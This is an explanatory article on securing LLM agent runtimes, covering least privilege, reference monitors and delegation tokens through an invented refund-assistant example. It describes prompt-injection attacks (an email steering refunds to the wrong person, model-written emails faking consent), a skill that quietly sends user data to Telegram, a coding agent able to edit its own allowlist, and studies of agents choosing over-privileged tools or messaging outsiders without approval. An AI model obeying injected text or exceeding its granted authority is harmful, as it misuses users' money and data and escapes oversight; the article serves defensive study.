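# Security of LLM agent orchestration runtimes: permissions, inherited vulnerabilities and the delay added by security controls

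## What is an agent orchestration runtime?

An agent orchestration runtime is the software that turns a language model's output, which is only text, into actions. It sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply specifies, sends the result back to the model and repeats until the task ends. A model running in this loop is called an agent. An agent can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task. Tools can be almost anything a program can operate, such as a web browser or a payment service. Many agents use them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

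The runtime's security is separate from the model's behaviour. The model can only propose actions, while the runtime holds the passwords, keys and files and carries the actions out. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime built around this split, in which the model proposes actions and the host program authorises them.

### One request, part by part

In this invented example, an online shop runs a refund assistant made of three agents. The main agent reads customers' mail, the lookup agent finds orders in the shop's database, and the refund agent sends money back through a payment service. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

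*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven parts of the runtime that stand between such a message and its effects. The first, the prompt builder, combines the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation, any stored notes and the email into one long text. The skill loader may add more from skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. A skill can change both what the model reads and what the program runs.

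The model reads this text and writes a reply, which may contain a tool call, meaning a request for the runtime to do something. Here, the request is to start the lookup agent with the customer's order number. The parser extracts the tool call from the reply and converts it into structured data. The permission gate checks whether the call is allowed, and the tool dispatcher runs the matching code. Many runtimes also check the form of the request. OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, compares the arguments with a formal description of what the tool accepts before running it, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. This check catches a malformed order number but not a correctly formed request to refund the wrong person.

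The network client handles outgoing traffic, here to the payment service. The memory writer saves results for the next turn or a later session. Then the loop starts again with the order record in the prompt, and on a later pass the main agent starts the refund agent. All of this can happen without anyone watching, and OpenClaw's default time limit for each attempt by a model is 48 hours.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can be unsafe even when each of these parts is correct. The model may refuse a dangerous request and the parser may drop the refusal. A harmless skill may run its setup code before the permission gate has checked it. These are ordinary software bugs, but the program also has access to the user's files and credentials, so a single missing check can let a stranger's text trigger an action on the machine. Every part also runs with the same permissions as the whole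 program, so nothing inside it stops a fault in one part from affecting the rest.

### Libraries and installed agents

How much damage such a fault can do depends on who decided what the program may access. LangGraph, LangChain and LlamaIndex are libraries, so the developer who builds an application with one chooses the application's permissions. If the shop built its refund assistant this way, its programmer could give the lookup agent a database account that can only read orders.

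An installed agent comes with its loop, tools and connections to the machine already set up. It runs with the full rights of the user who starts it, so it can immediately access that user's documents, browser and stored passwords.

OpenClaw's code had 446 published vulnerability notices by the time Zhang and colleagues audited it. By default, OpenClaw allows commands to run on the user's machine without approval prompts, which its *Security trust model* describes as an intentional choice. Sandboxing, which limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, is also off by default, according to its *The trust boundary*. The design assumes one trusted operator, or one team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority.

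The project's maintainers therefore close reports that show a manipulated model but no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. This is reasonable for a personal assistant that receives messages only from its owner, but it suits a refund assistant poorly because that assistant has to read email from strangers. For that case, OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends a separate reader agent, with read-only tools or none, that summarises the untrusted text and passes on the summary. It also warns that giving each email its own session separates the conversations but does not reduce the agent's permissions.

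### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the kettle email contains a further sentence, meant for the software and not for the shop's staff, asking for a refund on a larger order that belongs to someone else. This is prompt injection: text placed in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The attacker needs no account on the system. Web pages, attachments and shared documents serve as well as email, and *SudoBench* credits Greshake and colleagues with the first catalogue of this indirect form. (*SudoBench* (2026) is a test of whether agents respect the authorisation they have been given.)

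*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, traces the weakness to the model's input. Instructions and data both reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents have to take instructions from what they read. Tool documentation is supposed to change an agent's behaviour, and an agent summarising one bug report may rightly decide to read a second report that the first depends on. A filter that removed every instruction from incoming text would block attacks but also stop the agent from working properly. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about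 where instructions come from.

If the injected sentence works, the refund agent sends money to the wrong person, and the payment service receives a valid credential and a valid request. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone has tricked it into using its legitimate authority for their own purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that indirect prompt injection is this old problem in a new form. On that view, filtering malicious text doesn't fix the underlying problem, because the agent still has more authority than it needs. Reducing that authority is also only a partial fix if the runtime does not track whose words led to the call.

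The confusion can also start inside the runtime. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the runtime replaces older material with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a failure in which the summary quotes an outsider, the runtime labels the quotation as the user's words, and a later permission check relies on that label to approve an action the user never requested.

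### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Long before language models, one way to handle untrustworthy programs was least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. Under this principle, the refund assistant's main agent could only read mail and start the other two agents, the lookup agent could only read orders, and the refund agent could only return up to the price of the order to the card used to pay for it.

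The principle is harder to apply when the user sets the task by typing a request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should have access to that issue's page and comment box, and nothing else on the site. Nobody could have specified these permissions in advance, because the task did not exist until the user typed it. The developer of a phone app, by contrast, knows what the app is for and can set its permissions before anyone installs it.

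A list of permissions also needs something to enforce it, such as a reference monitor, which is a check that every access must pass. *Kairos* (2026), a system that places such a check between an agent and the outside world, gives the three classical requirements: the monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to validate. In an ordinary computer, the core of the operating system plays this role, because applications must go through it to open a file. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that the monitor must judge each request afresh rather than rely on an earlier approval, since circumstances may have changed.

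A permission gate inside an agent runtime is not necessarily tamper-proof. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a coding agent that could edit the settings file listing the commands it was allowed to run without asking. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves security guarantees for agents behind a monitor, but only under seven assumptions. Among them, the model must reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, new sessions must start with nothing left over from untrusted text, and attackers must be unable to write to any source the system treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders violates the last of these. The guarantees also fail if memory carries over between sessions or a browser is outside the monitor's control, and both are common in personal assistants.

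### Why designers assume a hijacked model

Christodorescu and colleagues argue against replacing the monitor with a model trained to refuse bad requests. They point out that a monitor which correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%, which an attacker can exploit. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, although engineers can sometimes prove this for conventional software. Attackers can also search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

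Many designers therefore assume that the attacker already controls the model's output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, call the model an "untrusted code generator" and tell operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) does not rely on the model to interpret outside content correctly or to enforce policy. *AGATE* (2026) gives no security weight to a model's statement that someone has approved an action. *Kairos* goes furthest and treats the whole agent as potentially hostile, including in what it tells the monitor about its purpose. OpenClaw's maintainers also tell their users to "assume the model can be manipulated".

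This is a design rule, not an estimate of how often models fail, and models have become much harder to hijack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. For most models, the success rate of a selected set of these attacks approached 100% within ten tries. A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), produced more than 8,000 successful attacks on 13 models. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest of 272,000 attacks with success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scoring explains part of the drop, because the contest OpenClaw cites counted an attack only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user.

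The newest models do better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the model's predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a significant gain over its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A 2% success rate is low for an agent that reads a private mailbox, but more worrying for one that reads a shop's mail, because anyone can write to the shop as often as they like.

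### The argument that injection cannot be fully stopped

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the most developed case against waiting for better models to solve prompt injection. Most defences try to separate instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think this is the wrong goal and borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Whether an agent should send a file depends on who asked, on whose behalf and under what understanding, and an attacker can lie about all of these.

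Their proof divides what the agent observes into evidence it can verify and claims it cannot. It then compares two possible states of the world that look identical to the agent. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has faked the same appearance. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, *p*, in both. The chance of doing harm in the attacker's world is *p*, and the chance of refusing a proper request in the other is 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

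In the refund assistant, the two worlds might differ in whether the shop's manager wrote a quoted note approving a late refund or the customer made it up. If the runtime can look up the approval in the shop's own records, it can distinguish the two cases and the dilemma disappears. If it cannot, a more capable model does not help. How much the dilemma matters therefore depends on how often such pairs occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not establish this, because it depends on what the agent can verify in a given deployment. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but the proof does not cover this forecast.

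Their experiments show that the problem is real for the models they tested. They had one model write and revise emails meant to make an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send messages its user had not authorised. Unrevised emails worked in 0.67% of cases and revised ones in 96.7%, mostly by inventing consent that the agent could not check. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacker had advantages, including a copy of the assistant's instructions and up to 45 tries per scenario, though its first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The tests predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

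A second experiment had no attacker. A colleague's email combined a request the agent was allowed to carry out with one that required writing to an outsider without approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never wrote to the outsider, while GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of scenarios. Stating limits explicitly evidently helps a lot, though users seldom do it.

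Pant and Lohani (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, also reach an impossibility result, but with a different argument. When trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representation, a model can identify the origin of a piece of text without error only if the two kinds never overlap there. This result rules out perfect prevention but not very low error rates, and it no longer applies if engineers enforce a separation outside the shared representation. The limit in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof is harder to avoid, because an email with an accurate label of origin can still contain a lie. A runtime could refuse to credit any approval quoted in a customer's email, but it would then reject genuine approvals as well as forged ones.

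No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. *Authorization Architectures* comes closest, arguing that systems should control the authority behind a call as well as the text that prompted it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own proposals include a similar approach, a layered design in which the model reasons about context and the surrounding system checks claims against records. Both approaches shift responsibility from the model to the runtime.

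### Permission, inherited flaws and delay

The runtime is poorly prepared to carry that burden. Agents tend to hold more permissions than their tasks need, and delegation can spread those permissions. If the main agent gives its own credentials to the refund agent, an instruction in a customer's email may be carried out with the authority of the whole shop. Narrower delegation tokens are meant to reduce this risk. Agents also inherit flaws from the runtimes, libraries, skills and services beneath them, so an attacker may not need to fool the model. Security checks on every tool call add delay to each step of the loop, which lengthens the customer's wait.

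## Why do agents hold more permission than their tasks need?

Agents usually get excess permission at setup, when someone gives them credentials before knowing which requests will arrive. One agent handles many kinds of request, so a single fixed grant must cover everything that any of them needs. If the shop's refund assistant also answers delivery questions and corrects addresses, it can still send money while answering a question about a late parcel. The excess during each task is whatever permission that task doesn't use, and it tends to grow with every new job the agent takes on.

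*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) examines a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories. One of GitHub's older access tokens lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. In 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could steer such an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after that may concern a different repository.

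Keeping an agent's permissions narrow means interrupting the user with permission prompts, and many people prefer to grant broad access. People were granting excess permissions before agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that accounts on cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Much of that excess does little harm because nobody uses it. Excess permissions are riskier with an agent because it decides which ones to use while running, and may do so after reading text written by a stranger.

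Common permission systems also cannot express what a task needs. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines OAuth, the standard by which people let one program act on their account with another. An OAuth permission typically names a kind of action, such as transferring money, but not the amount or the recipient. A user who wants to send $100 to Bob has to let the agent send any sum to anyone. Finer categories help only up to a point, because a permission written in advance cannot state values that are determined during the task, such as the amount in "a quarter of my balance".

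### Five levels of permission

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels at which a permission can be too broad. For the customer with the broken $40 kettle, a well-fitted grant might look like this:

| Level | What it limits | The kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model sees at all | The main agent sees tools for reading mail and starting the other two agents, and none for editing the shop's prices |
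| Call | Whether the present step needs the tool | The refund tool stays unavailable until the lookup agent has found the order |
| Arguments | The object, recipient and amount | This order, the card that paid for it, and at most $40 |
| Data returned | How much of a result reaches the model | The item, price and date, without the card number or the customer's other orders |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | The refund agent may make one refund and cannot open the mailbox |

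A permission can be narrow at one level and too broad at another. The injected sentence in the kettle email asked for a refund on someone else's larger order. Limiting the refund tool's arguments to the right order and amount would stop this. Hiding unneeded tools would not, because the task needs the refund tool, and neither would checking that some refund is due. The shop's programmer can choose the visible tools when building the assistant, but the right order and amount are different for every email. The delegation level raises further problems when permissions pass along a chain of agents.

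Even a good fit at all five levels may not be enough, because limits on single calls do not cover what an agent learns by combining their results. *Authorization Architectures* notes that an assistant with proper access to a calendar, location history, emails and contacts can infer relationships that none of those sources discloses alone.

### Choosing the more powerful tool

Excess permission would matter less if agents didn't use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with greater ones, and any of the six could complete it. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and audit log. The more powerful ones write directly to the employee database, skip the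 personnel department's processing or change every company directory using master credentials.

Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient, so the agent never needed a powerful one. Ordinary tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The agent had five turns, and Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

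Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After one such course of training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the requests used to measure over-privileged choices were harmless. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

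The scoring probably understates how often agents use powerful tools they do not need. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models. They point out that the original count leaves out cases where an agent uses a powerful tool after every ordinary tool has failed once, even though retrying any of them would have worked. By the original count, Kimi K2.5 was over-privileged in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one in only 7.9%, but it finished just 19.9% of the tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

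The headline figure of "more than 30%" describes agents that repeatedly encounter errors, so there is reason to read it as high. In the rerun, every ordinary tool failed on its first call, which is a harsh test. When no tools failed, two small Qwen models used powerful tools in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% and 87.7% when tools failed. The tools were simulated, and neither study includes Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Still, the agents chose the powerful tools without any attacker involved, and they could not have done so if they had never been given those tools.

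### Excess permission inside skills

Skills create another kind of excess when they tell an agent to take actions the user's task doesn't need. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a published skill called "deep-work" that records periods of concentrated work and charts them. The skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect details of the computer and its command history for sending out. The user may never notice, because the skill still produces the chart they asked for.

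Wu and colleagues call an action over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it, or if the task succeeds without it. The label therefore depends on the task. Uploading a report, for example, is over-privileged if the user did not ask to share it. Their system, SkillScope, maps a skill's written instructions and code into a single graph of actions and flags those that look out of place. For each flagged action, it generates user requests that would lead to the action, then runs the skill twice in isolation, once normally and once without the action. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it.

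Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (just under 10%) contained at least one over-privileged action. Written instructions caused the problem in 5,541 skills and code did in 1,498, including 449 where both did. In about 77% of the affected skills, the problem was only in the instructions, so a scanner that examined only code would miss it. Slightly more than half of the cases involved running commands or other operations beyond the task, and the rest involved collecting or sending too much data.

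The estimate seems fairly reliable. In a manual check of 300 flagged skills, about 94% of the findings were correct, and on a separate hand-labelled set SkillScope missed 5 of 100 over-privileged skills. In testing, 7,033 of 16,743 requests triggered an over-privileged action, but this rate is a poor guide to everyday use because Wu and colleagues generated only requests that led towards suspicious actions.

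SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that the excessive action runs only when the request requires it. This cut the number of triggered cases by 88.56% and broke none of the legitimate tasks in the test. However, the new condition is a written instruction that the agent's model has to interpret, so it offers little protection once an attacker controls the model.

### Narrowing the tools at each step

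One remedy is to change the available tools as the task proceeds. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, do this with software that wraps around an existing agent. Before the agent goes into use, AgenTRIM examines its code and test runs to list its tools, and labels each one low-risk if it only reads and high-risk if it changes something. At each step of a task, the filter looks at the calls the agent proposes:

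- If all of them are low-risk, every low-risk tool stays available.
- If all of them are high-risk, only the proposed tools are available.
- If the agent proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A separate model then judges each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks and 629 versions of them with attacks planted in the data. AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than the four defences supplied with the benchmark, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. However, it took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. Betser and colleagues took the results for other leading defences from those defences' own papers, so AgenTRIM's ranking against them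 is less certain.

The filter decides which high-risk tools to allow based on the agent's proposals. If the kettle email hijacks the refund assistant and the assistant proposes only a refund, the filter makes the refund tool available. Stopping the refund then depends on the judge detecting that the order belongs to someone else. The judge's summary draws on tool results, which can include the attacker's email. When Betser and colleagues removed the judge in a separate test, attacks succeeded more often.

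The risk labels also affect how much access an agent keeps. Under the default rule, a tool that reads the whole customer database counts as low-risk because it changes nothing, so it would remain available throughout the reading steps. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need their own labels.

### Deriving permission from the request

PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, controls permissions at the level of call arguments and treats the user's request itself as the grant of permission. The user signs the text of the request, and each service involved uses its own language model to translate that text into a short program. Conventional code then works out from the program which calls the service should expect and how each value in them should be derived.

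A user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase expects one payment to Citi, equal to a quarter of the balance. Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent cannot alter it on the way. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300, but asks the user first if the agent tries to pay $301 or to pay someone else. No permission remains after the task ends.

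In one test task, the user asks the agent to return $10 that a friend has just sent, but the user doesn't name an account. PAuth requires the recipient to be the sender of the matching payment in the bank's signed records, so injected text cannot redirect the money.

The test of PAuth covered 100 tasks and 634 improper calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth let none of the improper calls through without asking the user. It ran all 100 legitimate tasks without asking when the requests were fully specified, and 71 with the original wording. The other 29 requests omitted details, such as which "necessary channels" the agent should add a colleague to.

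The difficulty now lies in translating the user's request into the right scope. Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully, and they treat ambiguity as a separate problem. *Authorization Architectures* objects that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may produce a wider scope than the user intended. Later checks would not catch the resulting harmful calls, because they match the scope. A mistake by the translating model is less worrying, since it will usually leave out a legitimate call and lead to an unnecessary question.

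How well PAuth would limit the refund assistant depends on who writes the request. If the shop treats the customer's email as the request, the customer sets the scope. If a manager writes "handle today's refund emails", a model extracts the order numbers and amounts from untrusted mail. PAuth cannot predict these values, so it would ask the manager about each refund. It would work much better if the manager's request used only values from the shop's own records, such as the price of an order that the warehouse has marked as damaged.

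*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), which tests permissions limited to single tasks, avoids the translation by listing each task's permitted actions and resources in advance, and the model cannot add to the list. This removes one source of error but works only for tasks that somebody has foreseen, and unforeseen tasks led to broad permissions in the first place.

### Making permission part of planning

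Filters and derived scopes restrict the agent from outside, but the model that plans the work still lacks information about how much permission each option would use. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose providing it through a scheme they call elastic least privilege. The agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a fixed time, within limits set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually, and when the budget reaches zero the agent loses everything it has borrowed. A separate program issues and withdraws the permissions, so the scheme doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation.

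The price per minute is *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*), summed over the borrowed permissions. *w* is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. *h* rises when the agent makes repeated requests. *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. With one of these present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer always refuses a permission that would add the third. The session keeps its history, so an agent that has read private data still counts as having it after the permission expires.

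In a worked example, an agent has to repair a public project after reading bug reports from strangers. Read access uses 1.5 units of its budget per minute, and read and write access together use 12. The agent uses 93 units if it reads first, requests write access only after finding the fault, and returns both permissions promptly. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. These figures come from an illustrative simulation with arbitrary rates. Still, a budget strictly limits how much extra permission the agent can hold over time, provided that the agent cannot act without going through the issuer. The budget limits exposure more than harm, because the agent could leak a file in seconds.

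Parkinson and colleagues reran the 544 scenarios with a label in each tool's description giving its type of permission and a cost from 1 to 10, but enforced nothing. For the model Qwen3.5-397B, over-privileged choices by the original count fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels giving irrelevant response times produced no such fall. Most of the improvement came from runs that still used a powerful tool, but only after trying all the ordinary ones. The share of these runs rose by 15.1 points. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer the least power worked better, raising the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Almost half the runs still failed that standard, so labels cannot replace enforcement at each call.

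The refund assistant reads strangers' email, looks up customers' orders and sends money, which is the forbidden combination. Splitting the work among three agents would not help, because in Parkinson and colleagues' design sub-agents inherit the history of the session that started them. The shop's owner would have to approve each refund as an exception, or the shop would need a trusted step that passes only checked facts, such as an order number, to a separate session that has never seen the email.

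## What happens to permissions when one agent delegates to another?

Permissions often stay the same when one agent delegates to another. In many systems the runtime holds one broad credential, such as a key to the shop's payment account, and passes it unchanged to every sub-agent and tool. This is usually a bearer credential, which any program that presents it can use. The refund assistant's lookup agent would then hold a key that can send money, although its job is only to find orders. A customer who hijacked the lookup agent by hiding an instruction in a delivery note would gain as much as by hijacking the refund agent.

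Delegation also tends to lose the original purpose of a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the user wanted only a summary, and the sub-agent pays with a valid credential.

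In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) test how well current systems handle this problem. Like many designers, they assume that the model has been hijacked. A system meets their standard only if a hijacked agent still cannot exceed the authority it was explicitly given, a thief cannot use the agent's credential from another program, and the records show who authorised each action.

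### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi consider four threats:

- Confused deputy: an attacker misuses an agent's legitimate authority, as in the kettle email.
- Token theft: an attacker copies a credential from an agent or tool and uses it elsewhere.
- Privilege escalation: injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not need.
- Compromised sub-agent: an attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds too much authority, so the damage spreads beyond its task.

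They derive eight requirements for a system that can withstand these threats:

1. A service can trace each agent's authority back to a person's grant.
2. Each delegation can narrow that authority but never widen it.
3. A credential works only for the program it belongs to.
4. Credentials expire soon after issue.
5. Keys and secrets change automatically.
6. When someone withdraws a permission, every checkpoint learns of it promptly.
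7. A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to the chain of delegation behind it.
8. Software outside the model decides whether to allow each action.

Dantuluri and Sundi regard the last requirement as the most important, because a hijacked model that controls access can grant it. They also built a small runtime that follows common practice, with one broad credential for every agent and a model that decides what it may do. All four attacks succeeded against it. They were almost certain to, since the runtime met none of the eight requirements, and the result is weak evidence about real frameworks.

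### What four common frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi tested the agent framework LangGraph by running a real agent workflow in which a script replaced the model and requested actions outside the agent's task. For two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. For MCP, they read the July 2026 revision of its authorization specification.

By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements and stopped none of the four threats. This is a missing feature rather than a bug, because none of the three is presented as an authorization system and all leave authorization to the developer. Finished applications may therefore be safer than these defaults. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that LangGraph, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe do not check each call's actual values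 by default.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an authorization server issues a token, and the MCP server that receives it checks that the token is valid for that server and that local policy allows the call, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from accepting tokens meant for other services or forwarding a client's token unchanged. Forwarding would give the next service a misleading record of who was calling, and callers could avoid limits that depend on that record.

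A token for the payment server therefore does not work at the mail server. But nothing in the specification reduces what the token permits when the main agent hands it to the refund agent. Dantuluri and Sundi credit MCP with partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other three threats. Their detailed scores are rough, since one table gives MCP partial credit for changing keys and withdrawing permissions and another gives it none. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also makes authorization optional. Servers that run as local processes take their credentials from the machine's settings instead.

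### A refund through two hops

A delegation token replaces the shared credential with a signed statement of what one agent may do. Suppose the shop's manager approves a morning's refunds, and the refund agent starts a fourth agent, a payment agent, to deal with the payment service. The permissions then pass through two hops, and the limits might narrow like this:

| Limit | Main agent | Refund agent | Payment agent |
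|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Any order the warehouse has marked as damaged | Order 1182, the kettle | Order 1182 |
| Amount | Up to $200 per refund | Up to $40 | Up to $40 |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the order | The same card | The same card |
| Number of refunds | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Time | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Further hops allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the manager logs in, the main agent gets a token from a broker, a program outside the model that issues and checks tokens. To delegate the kettle refund, the main agent asks the broker for a token for the refund agent. The broker compares the request with the main agent's own token and refuses any request for wider permissions. The broker makes the same comparison when the refund agent starts the payment agent.

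Systems differ in which parts of the parent's and child's permissions they compare. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits the types of data an agent may move, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may reach. When an agent delegates, the child's grant may include only data types, operations and destinations that are in the parent's grant, and it must allow fewer further hops in the delegation chain. The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's.

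*AGENTCAP* instead keeps the action and the resource the same at every hop. A hop can change only the number of calls *b*, the expiry time *e* and the number of further hops *d*, with *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*. The main agent therefore could not narrow "any damaged order" to order 1182, and the shop would need a separate token for that order from the start.

Comparing each child with its parent does not limit what several children do together. The main agent could give 30 refund agents one refund each, and every token would pass the comparison, although the total exceeds the main agent's limit of 20. To prevent this, the broker has to keep a shared count of refunds.

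The broker also ties each token to the program that receives it, so the lookup agent could not use a copy of the payment agent's token. The payment agent's token expires after 30 seconds and covers one payment, the same limits as in *AGENTCAP*'s bank transfer example. For each payment, the log records the whole chain from the manager to the payment agent.

If the manager cancels the refunds, the broker revokes the main agent's token and every token derived from it, because a sub-agent still in a queue may start work later. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases in which an agent tried to send data after its task had ended this way. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five attempts, while DelegateGuard blocked them all.

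This arrangement protects the shop less well against a hijacked main agent, because the main agent chooses which order to refund. If the kettle email takes over the main agent, the agent can request a token for any refund within its own limits. The damage in this example would be small, because the money can only go back to customers whose orders really were damaged. If the first grant covered every order, the main agent could refund people who were owed nothing.

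The first grant therefore matters a lot. When Tran-Truong and colleagues gave their agents minimal permissions, none of 45 attacks succeeded. After they added one unneeded outside address to the first grant, 30 succeeded. DelegateGuard enforced the grant correctly in those cases, but the grant was too broad.

### What existing standards supply

Most parts of this scheme predate language-model agents. OAuth token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that records whom the program is acting for. It provides a traceable chain of delegation and short-lived tokens, but doesn't require each new token to grant narrower permissions than the last. The program also has to contact the issuer at every delegation.

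Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. The refund agent could add "only order 1182" to its token, and nobody further down the chain could remove that restriction. Macaroons therefore provide both a traceable chain and attenuation. They only partly address theft, expiry and revocation, and the identity company Okta writes that no major identity provider supports them natively.

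Workload identity protects against token theft by letting an issuer tie a token to one program. The SPIFFE standard gives each running program its own short-lived cryptographic identity and renews it automatically. This identity shows only which program is calling, so the payment service still needs a way to check what the manager authorised.

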